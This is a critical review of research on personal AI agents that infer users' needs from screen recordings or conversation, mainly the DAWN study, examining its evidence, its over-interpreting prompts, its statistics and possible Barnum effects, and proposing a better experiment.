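Participants in the test of DAWN also commented on their insights, often enthusiastically, and several asked for copies. One compared reading them to "looking at a mirror and finally understanding". Another thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion.

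These comments show that the insights resonated, but people also find horoscopes convincing. Psychologists who tested personality already knew about such reactions by the 1940s, and *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) reported a classroom experiment on them. Forer gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire and, a week later, handed each of them a personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book sold at a newsstand.

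The students rated how well the sketch revealed the "basic characteristics of your personality" on a scale from 0 to 5, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or 5. On average, they accepted about 10 of the 13 statements as true. People's tendency to accept general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves is now called the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

The question Forer asked his students is uncomfortably close to the one Zhao and colleagues used to measure depth. Zhao and colleagues define depth as explaining behaviour, but they asked participants to rate whether a statement revealed something important about who they were. Forer's students read that they had a great need for other people to like and admire them. Many people would probably agree that this revealed something important about them, though it does not distinguish them from anyone else.

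Some insights also resemble Barnum statements in form. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review of the research, lists several common types. One is the "double-headed" statement, which covers both a trait and its opposite. Another is a statement that is typical of the person's group, such as telling students that studying is not always easy. Forer's sketch included "Disciplined and self-controlled outside, you tend to be worrisome and insecure inside", which 35 of the 39 students accepted. One of the lattice's insights was that a doctoral student was rigorous and organised when others were present, but often switched tasks and felt uncertain when working alone.

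That insight may be true and well supported, but it would also fit many doctoral students. All 12 participants in the test of DAWN were students. Zhao and colleagues sorted 53 insights from that test into themes that included academic pressure, avoidance under pressure, balancing roles, peer influence and difficulty with switching tasks.

Other evidence suggests that the insights were more than horoscopes. Dickson and Kelly found that people accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones, and many of the insights were unflattering. Some were also quite specific, such as one about a student who delayed important applications until the deadline but was thorough about minor personal decisions. Participants also rejected some of the insights.

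The apparent authority of a method can also produce the Barnum effect. In one experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, people judged a general profile to be deeper when they thought it came from a Rorschach inkblot test rather than a questionnaire. Several days of screen recording might impress people in the same way, but this cannot easily explain why the insights scored so much higher for depth than the GUM statements, which came from the same recordings. A simpler explanation is that the question about depth contrasts who people are with what they do, and GUM mostly describes what they do.

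Language models can produce convincing personal descriptions from very little evidence. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, used a popular prompt to ask ChatGPT what it could tell him about himself that he might not know. ChatGPT praised his "natural ability" to create robust and resourceful tools, though its memory held only a few notes about him, mostly on his software projects. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of fortune-telling with language models on Chinese social media, found that many users who expressed a view considered the results highly accurate, though people who doubt fortune-telling were unlikely to join those discussions. It attributes the perceived accuracy largely to the Barnum effect and confirmation bias.

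Willison advises reading the stored notes before reading the model's interpretation of them. The lattice has far more material than ChatGPT had about Willison, and its links let users check the evidence in a similar way. But people may not follow the links. Sapkota and colleagues found that several participants accepted Tempo's statements without looking at the evidence, because they found the statements validating.

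Researchers could separate truth from resonance with a better test. In Zhao and colleagues' study, participants rated only statements about themselves. If they also rated insights about other participants, without knowing whose they were, researchers could compare the two sets of ratings to see how specific each insight was to the person it described. This would be a demanding test for a group of computer science students with similar lives. An easier option is to add a question about uniqueness. Dickson and Kelly describe studies in which students rated a general profile as accurate but, when asked directly, recognised that it did not describe them as unique individuals.

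Many insights also imply predictions. The insight that a student delays important applications, for example, can be tested against what she does at the next deadline. Forer warned that a correct prediction does not prove the theory behind it, because a different theory may predict the same thing. The student might delay because she is afraid of rejection, or because her supervisor is slow to send comments. Still, a failed prediction would count against the insight, whatever the student thought of it.

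Asking people again after a few weeks would be less useful. Someone who has read an insight, liked it and discussed it with friends may later agree with it partly because it has changed how they see themselves. Dickson and Kelly cite an experiment in which people read an astrological profile and then filled in a personality questionnaire. Those whose profiles had called them dominant rated themselves as more dominant.

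### Prompts that encourage over-interpretation

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to over-interpret behaviour, and one participant described some insights as "dramatized". The researchers suggest that the model could estimate its uncertainty or decline to interpret. Their published prompts point to more immediate causes of the over-interpretation.

The prompt for a single session requires the model to "produce at least 3 insights". The same minimum applies to a day of routine email and a day full of revealing choices. Four days of recording therefore produce at least 12 insights before the model compares any of the days.

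An interpretation supported by only one day can pass into the final output, even though the upper layer compares days partly to distinguish lasting patterns from those tied to one situation. The prompt for this step instructs the model to consider which insights recur and which appear only in specific situations, but also to include any insights it could not merge, adding that "It is important to not lose any unique insights". The context label may limit the damage, but a label such as "applies when writing under a deadline" does not show the user that the evidence came from only one day.

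Together, these instructions set a minimum number of guesses and then protect those guesses from removal. The researchers sorted 53 insights by theme, 37.9% of those produced for the 12 participants. That implies about 140 in total, or nearly 12 per person from three days of recording. If all of these were final insights, the model did not condense much. Tempo, by contrast, produced an average of 4.9 goals per person from a week of data. It treats an activity as provisional until it recurs in several batches of data, and a later step merges redundant goals.

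The session prompt's definition of an insight adds to the problem. In it, an insight is "a remarkable realization" that helps with a design challenge and often grows from contradictions between two of the user's attributes. Almost the same words appear in a design handout from Comox Valley Schools (2022). The prompt even keeps a reference to "quadrants", although the lattice has none. The quadrants belong to the handout's empathy map, a chart for sorting what a person says, does, thinks and feels.

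A designer can start a project with a striking but doubtful idea and drop it if it leads nowhere, but DAWN may use the same idea to describe a real person. A model that must find something remarkable and looks for contradictions is also likely to write the double-headed statements that people easily accept.

The model starts interpreting behaviour before it writes any insights. The paper defines observations as factual descriptions, but the main goal stated in the prompt that generates them is to bridge the gap between what users do and what they "THINK / FEEL". That prompt includes a sensible warning that someone who reads a sad article is not necessarily sad, but the next prompt presents the results as traits "from direct observation" of what the user is doing, thinking and feeling. If the first model infers anxiety from a long pause, the second model receives the anxiety as an observed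 fact.

Most of this would be easy to change. The session prompt could allow the model to return no insights, and the observation prompt could keep actions separate from guesses about feelings. The software could also hold back any insight based on a single day until evidence from another day supports it. That would delay some true and useful insights, especially about rare events, but the user would have fewer unsupported ones to correct.

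## Turning inferred needs into agent actions

Before an agent can act on insights about how someone works, DAWN has to find a task the person is working on, choose the relevant insights, and turn them into something software can carry out. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the insights came from the first three days of screen recordings and the tasks from the last day.

### DAWN's pipeline

In DAWN, a model that can read images goes through the last day's screenshots, ten at a time, and notes what the user is doing. A reasoning model then combines these small activities into larger tasks, such as applying for research grants. It is prompted to favour tasks that are open-ended, take several steps, are hard to complete alone and have no clear end. DAWN would therefore probably pass over a meeting that needed rescheduling, even if the user wanted help with it.

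Another language model scores each task from 0 to 1 for how much personal knowledge would help. A score up to 0.2 means a generic assistant would do just as well, and a score of 0.7 or more means a deep understanding of the user would significantly change the response. The same task can score differently for different users. For example, someone learning to program might benefit from personal help with writing a sorting function that a software engineer may not need. DAWN keeps only tasks that score above 0.75. The researchers chose this cut-off in pilot tests because they preferred missing some tasks to offering personal help where it added little.

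The scoring prompt mixes up two questions, first how much a personal agent would *improve* the handling of the task and then how *different* the response would be. A wrong insight also makes a response different, so it could raise a task's score above the cut-off.

For each remaining task, DAWN retrieves the two most relevant insights using a cross-encoder, a model that reads the task and an insight together and scores how well they match. Zhao and colleagues found that including too many insights made the proposals generic, probably because the model was trying to serve many competing aims. They cite similar reasoning in *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), which compares training a model for many goals to design by committee. Three of DAWN's four developers also worked on that paper. Zhao and colleagues give no ratings for one, two or five insights, so two is a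 practical choice rather than a measured optimum.

Selecting so few insights makes each one matter more. The study's 35 tasks had room for 70 insights, but apparently only 53 different ones were used, so some must have been used for more than one task. Unlike GUM's propositions, the insights have no confidence scores, so a poorly supported insight that matches the task well can be selected over a better-supported one.

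The task, the two insights and a list of the agent's abilities then go into a single prompt, which instructs a language model to:

1. reframe the task in light of the insights, for example as the "How might we...?" questions that designers use;
2. think of a wide range of possible actions;
3. rank them by how much they would benefit this user;
4. remove any that the agent could not carry out;
5. select the best two that remain.

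The agent can read and write local files, Google Drive documents and Apple Calendar events. It can also make slides, search the web and draft messages. It cannot act in the physical world or remember anything from one run to the next. It could put a week's work plan in someone's calendar, but could not check back on Thursday to see whether the plan was working.

The user can add information before starting the agent. A "Research Agent" then collects the material the action requires, and an "Execution Agent" uses it to produce the document, slides or calendar entries.

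### A report on AI and social media

On her last day of recording, one participant was working on a project report about AI and social media. The task was open-ended and took many steps, so it suited DAWN's criteria, and it scored above 0.75. DAWN retrieved two insights about her:

- She used AI tools and other outside resources to deal with uncertainty in her work, not to go faster.
- She switched rapidly between platforms and browsed social media as a way of managing difficult tasks, sometimes more often when the work felt uncertain.

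These insights change the question from what the report should contain to how she can keep working on it. One possible reframing is "How might we make the next step clear enough that she doesn't drift away?" An agent that watched her screen for days and interrupted her browsing might address that question. But DAWN's agent has no memory between runs, so that solution would fail the feasibility check, while a plan in her calendar would pass.

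DAWN proposed a "Focused Work Session Structurer". The agent would divide the remaining work into small tasks, each with a clear finishing point, and schedule breaks in Apple Calendar. Its stated purpose was to make it clearer what to do next and prevent unproductive switching between tasks. The Research Agent would first have to find out how much of the report she had written, and the Execution Agent would then create the plan and the calendar entries.

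The comparison agent, which had information about the task but no insights, proposed an outline that would list the report's sections, the key points for each complex concept and some ideas for discussing the effects on society.

An outline also reduces uncertainty, so the first insight alone could have led to either proposal. The breaks and the concern about switching come from the second insight, which is easier to get wrong here. A student writing about social media has a good reason to look at it, and a screenshot of a feed may not show whether she is doing research or avoiding work. She gave the work session at least 6 out of 7 for addressing her needs, so the interpretation probably suited her. If it had been wrong, DAWN would have offered to manage a problem she didn't have, while the outline would have been just as useful.

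### Just-in-time objectives

Lam and colleagues use much less data to infer a more modest *just-in-time objective*, a short statement of what the user is trying to achieve at the moment, such as "clarify the abstract's research contribution". Each objective has a name, a one- or two-sentence description and a weight from 1 to 10 for its estimated importance. They justify this narrow focus by analogy with calculus, arguing that a person's aims are simpler over a few minutes than over a year, just as a curve looks straight over a small enough interval.

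The system can infer an objective from a single screenshot. A language model infers whether the user is writing or reading, what kind of work it is, how far along it is, who it is for, and what an ideal version would have that the current one lacks. It also predicts how the user would react to different kinds of help. After each step, it revises its list of likely goals.

The system then adds the objective to the prompt that generates several candidate outputs and to the prompt that scores them from 0 to 1, and picks the one with the highest score. Lam and colleagues built this into Poppins, a browser extension that either gives feedback from simulated experts or writes the code for a small interactive tool. Users can see the objective and edit it, replace it or choose another.

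In one case, a participant's screenshot showed a handbook for teaching assistants with an unresolved comment about clarifying their role. A model given no objective suggested a tool to help assistants understand their course options. When given the inferred objective "Enhance TA role description", it suggested a tool that would expand the description with concrete examples of professional behaviour. The objective made the help more relevant, but it restated work already on the page and did not explain why the participant had left the comment unresolved. DAWN's insights are meant to answer that kind of question.

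Lam and colleagues ran two rating studies. In one, 14 people captured their browser over three days, and a script selected five screenshots from each person that seemed suitable for AI help. In the other, 205 online participants each uploaded two screenshots of moments when they might want help. Participants rated the top-weighted objective from −3 to 3, then chose between outputs the same model made from the same screenshot with and without an objective.

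| | 14 participants | 205 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the objective | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Average usefulness of the objective | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| Preferred the suggested expertise made with an objective | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Preferred the tool design made with an objective | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| Preferred the feedback made with an objective | 71.4% | 66.1% |

If the objectives made no difference, each preference rate would be about 50%, so they clearly helped. In the larger study, however, participants first chose their most important goal from three inferred ones or wrote their own. The system used that choice, but the model without an objective never received it. That study's preference rates therefore measure the value of an inferred goal that the user has confirmed, not of the system's unaided guess.

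The choices also show how often the system would have guessed wrong without asking. Participants picked the top-weighted objective as most important only 42.9% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from random choice among the three. They rated 76.6% of the top-weighted objectives as accurate or very accurate, so an objective can accurately describe someone's work without being what they most want help with.

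In a third study, 17 people spent an hour using Poppins and an ordinary chat assistant on their own writing. They rated the quality of expert feedback at 2.0 on average for Poppins and 1.41 for the chat assistant. The paper reports this difference as significant at the 5% level, but its test statistic (*z* = −1.75) is significant at that level only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. Differences in usefulness, relevance and control were smaller and not significant. Participants also credited the simulated experts, which drew on web searches, so the inferred objective may not explain all of the improvement.

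Participants rated the custom-built tools no higher than chat. The same share, 64.7%, called each useful, and slightly fewer rated the tools as good quality. Eleven of the 17 preferred the expert feedback to the tools, often because they wanted comments on their writing rather than another piece of software. Poppins had inferred a relevant goal for most of them but offered the wrong kind of help.

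Participants could correct the system but rarely did. Some hovered over a control or said aloud that they wanted to change something, then left it alone. Editing took several clicks, and generating a new result could take minutes. Lam and colleagues also saw people confirm goals quickly unless the goals were noticeably wrong, and warn that a system could steer users this way. One participant said of a goal that Poppins had inferred, "I just didn't know until I saw it." The participant may have discovered a goal they already had or adopted a reasonable suggestion.

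### Finding the need in conversation

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, start from the idea that people often don't know what they want until they see possibilities. Someone who asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" may be unable to answer "What kind of tone?" After reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant, they may realise they want something revealing but restrained.

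To train a model to help with this, the researchers built a simulated user with a hidden tree of wishes. The user might start knowing only that a poem should include an animal. Below that wish is "a pet", and below that are "a cat" and "indoors". The user can ask only for wishes it has already discovered. It discovers a more specific one when the model asks about it directly or produces a draft that satisfies it. Several near misses together can also move the user closer to a discovery.

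The model receives a reward after each reply:

reward = number of newly discovered wishes − penalty for length

The penalty is at most 1, so even a very long reply gets a reward of at least 1 if it uncovers two wishes. A long reply that uncovers only one may get no more than a short reply that uncovers none. Training on this reward encourages the model to offer alternatives while the user is vague and to refine a single draft once the user becomes specific.

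In simulated creative-writing conversations, the best trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 45.2% for discovery, compared with 39.0% when the researchers only instructed the model to help users discover what they wanted. The trained version also wrote about a third less. But training did not help a Llama model on technical writing, where its best trained version scored 49.0% and the original scored 49.1%. Models that mostly asked clarifying questions did poorly, but the simulator's rules made that likely, because its users cannot answer a general question about a wish they haven't discovered.

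The researchers then tested the approach on 75 people, who each wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, these percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people, so the trained model's lead over the original was one person. But its users were satisfied earlier in the conversation, and some felt that it had anticipated their thoughts. Others found the options overwhelming, and one complained that the model deleted an idea after being asked to adjust it.

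Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form a wish during the conversation rather than uncover one they already had, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. The simulator cannot test this because its tree fixes every wish in advance. When a real user accepts an option, it looks the same whether they already had the wish or formed it during the conversation.

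*PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes PROPER, a system that looks for needs the user may not know enough to mention. A trained model reads the request and any conversation history and lists relevant considerations that are missing. The system selects a limited number of these and uses them to revise an ordinary answer. When someone with type 1 diabetes asked what would happen if they caught the coronavirus, PROPER's answer covered the likely severity as well as vaccination, precautions and the added risk from other conditions.

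PROPER's selection step is meant to favour considerations that the model is confident about, that relate to requests the first answer missed, and that don't repeat one another. But the printed formula subtracts the score for relating to missed requests, which would penalise the considerations that do. Anyone rebuilding PROPER from the paper should check that sign.

With GPT-5 as the judge, PROPER's medical answers beat those of the underlying Llama model 89% of the time. On programming problems, plain GPT-4 beat PROPER with Llama 69% of the time, perhaps because a well-defined problem leaves fewer needs to uncover. No people rated the answers, and the judging criteria rewarded covering missing considerations, which the researchers designed PROPER to do. Kaur and colleagues note that a wrongly inferred consideration could have unintended consequences for vulnerable patients.

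### What a wrong inference does in each design

| Design | Where the inferred need is stored | Whether the user sees it | What an error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN | In a lattice built from days of recordings | Partly, through the description of the proposed action | Can distort proposals for several tasks |
| Just-in-time objectives | In a short objective for the current work | Yes, and can edit it | Affects both the candidates and the choice among them |
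| DiscoverLLM | In the conversation | Yes, as options and drafts | Wastes a turn, or shapes the result if the user accepts it |
| PROPER | In a temporary list for one request | Only as additions to the answer | Adds irrelevant or misleading material |

Suppose the student writing about social media had been browsing for research. DAWN could still treat her browsing as avoidance and plan breaks around it, then use the same insight for her next assignment. She might notice the mistake when the proposal mentions "unproductive task-switching", but the pipeline has no step where she can correct the insight itself. She could decline the action, but DAWN would not necessarily receive her reason.

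Poppins might make a similar mistake and infer from a screenshot of her feed that she wanted to concentrate better. She would see that goal in plain words and could change it, and the mistake would not carry over to later work. If she left the goal unchanged, however, the scoring step would compound the mistake by favouring whichever output best served the wrong goal. Lam and colleagues observed that the selected outputs strongly reflected the objective but were not necessarily the best by a general standard of quality.

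DiscoverLLM and PROPER would not have the recordings, so they could not misread her browsing, but they would also miss a real avoidance problem unless she mentioned it. DiscoverLLM might offer her several angles for the report, and PROPER might add a point about sources that she hadn't considered. Either suggestion could be unhelpful, but she would be judging the text in front of her rather than a theory about her character.

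Asking users to choose between inferred goals seems to work better than offering an edit button, which is a weak safeguard if they seldom press it. When the online participants had to pick from three inferred goals or write their own, 57% chose something other than the system's first guess. DAWN could similarly show the student two or three reframings of her task before proposing anything. She could easily tell "help me stay focused" from "help me decide what to argue" and choose one without explaining her motives.

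## The rating study of actions steered by inferred needs

To find out whether people thought DAWN's proposals met their needs, Zhao and colleagues recruited 12 students at three North American universities, none of whom had taken part in the comparison with GUM. Four were undergraduates and eight graduate students, in subjects ranging from computer science to linguistics. Eleven used language models at least once a day. Each participant installed DAWN, recorded their screen for at least four days and then rated a set of proposals. The researchers paid each participant $50, plus $25 for an optional interview, which all but one did.

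Each participant was meant to rate proposals for three tasks, but the total came to 35 tasks, so one participant must have had only two that passed DAWN's filter. Most of the tasks were academic, such as writing a literature review or planning how to finish a dissertation. A few concerned job hunting, including one about a LinkedIn profile.

Participants rated four proposals for each task, two from DAWN and two from the comparison agent, for a total of 140. Zhao and colleagues wanted the comparison agent to resemble popular personal agents such as OpenClaw, which by default work from the immediate task. If the task was writing a grant proposal, for example, the comparison agent's context might include that the user was writing with her advisor and that the subject was quantum physics.

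### The questions

Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). For immediate utility, they rated how far an action would "assist with the immediate task", and for underlying needs, how far it would "address underlying personal needs related to completing this task". Novelty was the average of their ratings for how far the action would change their strategy and how far it introduced "an approach you would not have considered on your own".

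Participants had to decide what their underlying need was while reading a proposal that already implied one, because the survey did not ask them to write down their needs first. One participant said in the interview that a proposal "articulated a vision that I didn't know I needed", but also that it described something they were already trying to do by hand. As with the goals that Poppins inferred, a high rating doesn't prove that the need existed beforehand.

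### Needs, utility and novelty

| | DAWN | Comparison agent | Difference | Paired t-test | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses underlying needs | 4.60 | 3.84 | +0.76 | t = 2.69, p = 0.01 | +0.78, p = 0.002 |
| Immediate utility | 4.87 | 4.87 | 0.00 | t = 0.00, p = 1.00 | 0.00, p = 1.00 |
| Novelty | 3.59 | 3.16 | +0.43 | t = 1.83, p = 0.07 | +0.42, p = 0.06 |

DAWN did better than the comparison agent on underlying needs by every test the researchers ran. On the rating scale, DAWN's average fell between "moderately" and "quite a bit", and the comparison agent's fell between "slightly" and "moderately". The t-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.3 points for the difference, so the improvement could be barely noticeable or quite large.

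Ratings also varied a lot within each condition, with standard deviations of 1.72 for DAWN and 1.56 for the comparison agent. If one proposal were drawn at random from each agent, DAWN's would get the higher rating about 63% of the time, counting ties as half and assuming roughly bell-shaped ratings. DAWN has an advantage, but a user would still often prefer the other agent's proposal.

The 70 pairs of ratings came from only 12 people, and ratings from the same person tend to be similar. The mixed model partly accounts for this by allowing some people to give higher ratings overall and some tasks to receive them. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, however, the model assumes that insights help everyone by the same amount. If insights helped four people a great deal and the other eight hardly at all, another group of 12 might give a rather different average. The paper doesn't report results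 for individual participants, so readers can't check how much the benefit varied between them.

Ordinary needs may explain why the comparison agent scored as high as 3.84 without inferring anything about the user. People need to finish their reports, and an outline helps them do that. The question did not exclude such needs.

The result for novelty is less certain. The confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 0.9 points, and both averages were below the middle of the scale. In the interviews, though, participants noticed a difference in kind. One called the comparison agent's actions "end-to-end completion" and another called the agent an "implementation tool". Four said these actions resembled how they already used language models, while three called DAWN's more creative. The interviewers labelled the two sets "Banana" and "Orange" and randomised which appeared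 on the left, but participants could probably guess easily from the content which set was the personal one.

### Proposals with high and low ratings

Of DAWN's 70 proposals, 28 scored 6 or 7 for addressing underlying needs, which is twice as many as the comparison agent managed. Another 10 scored 1 or 2, and the remaining 32 fell in between. The paper gives three examples from each end:

| Rating | What DAWN offered to do | Benefit stated in the proposal |
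|---|---|---|
| 6 or 7 | Write questions that test the user's understanding of his own literature review | Lets him use AI to check his thinking without getting the answers |
| 6 or 7 | Make a statistics revision summary in layers, from key formulas to proofs | Lets her study at whatever depth she can manage |
| 6 or 7 | Divide a report into small tasks, with breaks in the calendar | Makes the next step clear and prevents unproductive switching |
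| 1 or 2 | Put all the information about an internship programme in one document | Means fewer repeated questions for the user to answer |
| 1 or 2 | Draft the missing parts of a fellowship application from existing documents | Makes it easier to start, because revising is easier than facing a blank page |
| 1 or 2 | Organise research findings into themes, with next steps and checkpoints | Closes a gap between awareness and action |

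The agent helps the user do the thinking or writing in the three successful examples, but mostly produces the finished work in the three unsuccessful ones. The researchers chose these six from 38 proposals at the two extremes, so the pattern may not hold for the rest, though the list of questions from the doctoral committee also fits it. If it does hold, some of DAWN's advantage might have little to do with knowing the individual, because a developer could instruct any agent to help students do their own work.

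The failed fellowship proposal shows that DAWN has to infer what would help a user as well as why the user is stuck. The proposal probably came from the insight about a student who put off important applications until the deadline. That insight may have been accurate, but a student who delays an application may not want software to draft it. She might want the committee to read her own words, or she might be stuck because she hasn't decided what to study.

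Low expectations of the agent could also have reduced some ratings. One participant said she would find DAWN's actions helpful but doubted, from past experience, that the agent could carry them out.

### Carrying out the actions

So far, participants had rated written descriptions of actions. In a separate test, the researchers picked one of each participant's tasks at random and had the agent carry out one proposal from each condition. Participants then judged whether the agent had done what each proposal described, and how well.

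The agent completed 72.2% of these actions. The paper does not report how many actions there were, but 72.2% matches 13 out of 18, which would mean that nine participants judged two each. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is about 49% to 88%.

The paper reports an average quality rating of 3.78, which is impossible on its stated scale of −3 ("very poorly") to +3 ("very well"). The score is probably on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4, because the paper describes it as between "somewhat poorly" and "neither poorly nor well". That would put quality slightly below neutral, or about −0.2 on the stated scale. Participants' average rating of how important the tasks were, 5.71, is also above its scale's stated maximum of 3 and makes sense only as a high score out of 7.

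Some failures had little to do with motives. For a grant application, the agent used outdated or unsuitable information from the participant's Google Drive. In another case, it had to label research findings as "widely supported" or "emerging evidence" and got the labels wrong. The agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models would probably complete more of the actions, but they could still use an outdated file.

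Zhao and colleagues do not report completion or quality separately for the two conditions. Participants preferred DAWN's proposals for their underlying needs, but the published results do not show whether they also preferred what the agent made.

Good proposals can lead to disappointing results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) describes an experiment in which 43 expert researchers carried out ideas written by other experts or by a language model. Scores for the language model's ideas fell significantly more between proposal and finished project than scores for the experts' ideas, on every measure. Language models wrote all the proposals in the DAWN study, so this result does not predict which agent's scores would fall more if its proposals were carried out. But DAWN's actions may depend more on what happens afterwards. For example, a calendar full of short work sessions helps a student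 only if she follows it, while she can judge an outline as soon as she opens it.

### How much immediate utility could DAWN have lost?

The two averages for immediate utility were identical, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that users don't have to choose between immediate utility and longer-term benefit. But the study could have missed a real loss in immediate utility, as with the accuracy of the insights.

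The size of the difference that the study could have missed depends on how closely the paired ratings moved together, which the paper does not report for utility. For underlying needs, the published figures imply almost no correlation within pairs. Assuming the same for utility, the standard error of the difference is

√((1.48² + 1.47²) / 70) ≈ 0.25

where 1.48 and 1.47 are the standard deviations in the two conditions. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.5 to +0.5. If DAWN's actions really were half a point less useful, a study of this size would have detected it only about half the time. A loss of 0.7 points would have shown up about four times in five.

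The data rule out a large loss of usefulness but not a modest one. This is still better evidence than the study of insights gave for their accuracy, because if half a point were the largest acceptable loss, the utility result would pass a formal test and the accuracy result would not. But the utility result passes only if the 70 pairs are treated as independent. If DAWN's effect on utility varied from person to person with a standard deviation of half a point, the interval would widen to about ±0.6 and the result would probably fail.

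The average could also be zero if DAWN's proposals were more useful for some tasks and less useful for others. For a student whose report is due tomorrow morning, for example, practice questions might be better for understanding, but an outline would be more useful tonight. If usefulness does vary this way, an assistant would need to work out which kind of task it had.

### Other explanations for the higher ratings

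DAWN's proposals often state the need they are meant to serve. Of the seven different DAWN proposals printed in the paper, six say how the action will help the user, such as by making the next step clearer. The two printed proposals from the comparison agent only describe an outline. A proposal that names a need has an obvious advantage when raters are then asked whether the action addresses personal needs.

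Naming a need was not enough to earn a high rating, since all three low-rated examples did so. Outside evidence on whether personal wording raises ratings is mixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system recommended stocks, either with or without linking the same evidence to the participant's own circumstances. The personal version moved people further towards the recommendation, but they did not rate it as more correct, more trustworthy or better in quality. This suggests that personal wording does not raise ratings in general, but the ratings did not cover personal needs, which a personal sentence would be most likely to affect. The experiment also gives a reason to measure behaviour, because people's choices changed in a way that their ratings did not show.

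A flattering description may raise ratings more. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people rated fictitious predictions about themselves as more personalised, reliable and useful when the predictions were favourable. In one of DAWN's examples, the student who received questions about his literature review also read that he preferred to verify his own thinking, a flattering description. The low-rated fellowship proposal implied that its reader had trouble getting started. But the high-rated plan for work sessions implied that its reader was easily distracted, so flattery cannot explain all the examples.

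People can feel that help is personal even when it isn't. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) randomly assigned 331 people to write a marketing campaign with a generic, partly personalised or fully personalised assistant. About 90% of people in each personalised group thought the assistant was tailored to their preferences, compared with 72.4% in the generic group. Personalisation raised the share, but most of the people who thought their personalised assistant was tailored to them would probably have thought the same of the generic one.

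The choice of tasks also favoured DAWN. Its filter had access to the insights and kept only tasks where personal knowledge seemed likely to help. This is reasonable for a product, but the gain of 0.76 points applies only to the tasks it kept. The paper does not report how many tasks DAWN discarded. If one in five passed, and insights made no difference to the rest, the average gain over all the user's tasks would be about 0.15 points.

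The biggest gap in the design is that no condition gave the agent only ordinary facts about the person. DAWN had both information about the person's life beyond the task and an interpretation of their motives, while the comparison agent had neither. A condition using GUM propositions could have separated the effects of the two. An agent given the facts that a student had three deadlines this week and usually worked late might have proposed the same short work sessions without any theory about avoidance.

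Kelley and colleagues give some reason to take that possibility seriously. Their assistant used a survey of participants' traits and an interview about their experience and working style, rather than motives inferred from days of screen recordings. People who worked with the fully personalised version still produced better campaigns than those who worked with the generic one.

The two agents may also have had different instructions. The paper prints DAWN's prompt for reframing tasks and ranking actions, but no equivalent prompt for the comparison agent. If that agent had simpler instructions, some of the gain may have come from the extra brainstorming.

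### A better experiment

A new study could test these explanations by giving the same model different information and keeping everything else the same:

| Information in addition to the task context | What the condition would test |
|---|---|
| None | The starting point for the other comparisons |
| A general instruction to help users do their own work | Whether a change of style explains the gain |
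| Plain facts about the user, such as GUM propositions | Whether any personal knowledge is enough |
| Insights about the user | Whether inferred motives add anything to the facts |
| Insights about a different participant | Whether the insights need to be true of this user |
| A need the user wrote down beforehand | How well the agent does when it doesn't have to guess |

The most important comparison is between an agent given facts and one given insights. The facts and insights should be similar in number and length, so that neither agent has more information. Using insights about a different participant would test for the Barnum effect, if the participants were more varied than DAWN's 12 students.

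If the agent did badly in the last condition, even with a need that the user had stated, the problem would lie in turning needs into actions. If it did well there but badly with insights, the inference would be at fault. *AdaptArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, similarly compares agents that have no profile of the user, a profile that a model has reconstructed from past behaviour, and the correct profile.

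Every agent should use the same prompt, including the steps for reframing and ranking. Participants should see the proposals in a random order, without knowing which condition each came from. For half the proposals, the researchers could delete the phrase that explains the benefit to the user. If DAWN's advantage disappeared without the phrase, the wording was responsible, not the action. The tasks should be a random sample of what people were doing, including some that DAWN's filter would reject.

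The agent should then carry out the actions, and the researchers should measure the results. For the doctoral student, they could have someone ask her new questions and score her answers without knowing which kind of help she had received. For the report on social media, they could record whether she finished on time and have markers grade the report. Kelley and colleagues scored finished campaigns with a language model that was not told which assistant had helped, and its scores correlated well (r = 0.72) with those of 200 human experts. Grades would not capture every need, so participants should also say a week or two later whether the help had been worth having.

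A longer study needs a control group for the whole period, because people's opinions of an assistant change as they get used to it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a language model on five consecutive days. The model used no personal information with the first group, information from earlier sessions with the second, and survey answers with the third. Changes in how useful and competent people found the model depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Without the first group, the researchers might have attributed an effect of familiarity to personalisation.

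Akbulut and colleagues also registered their plan in advance and calculated how many people they needed. For the comparison between facts and insights, a rough calculation is possible from the DAWN results. The number of paired ratings needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is approximately

(2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

where *d* is the true difference and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, which was about 2.36 for underlying needs. If facts alone accounted for half of DAWN's gain, *d* would be 0.38 and the study would need about 300 pairs. With six pairs per person, that means about 50 people, or more if the effect varies between them. Showing that immediate utility falls by no more than a quarter of a point would take about 600 pairs, or 100 people. Either is a manageable size for a study, although collecting four days of screen recordings from 100 people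 would be a lot of work.

### Follow-up work since April 2026

No independent replication of the DAWN study appears to have come out by early December 2026. Zhao and colleagues have published their code, so another team would not have to rebuild the system from the paper.

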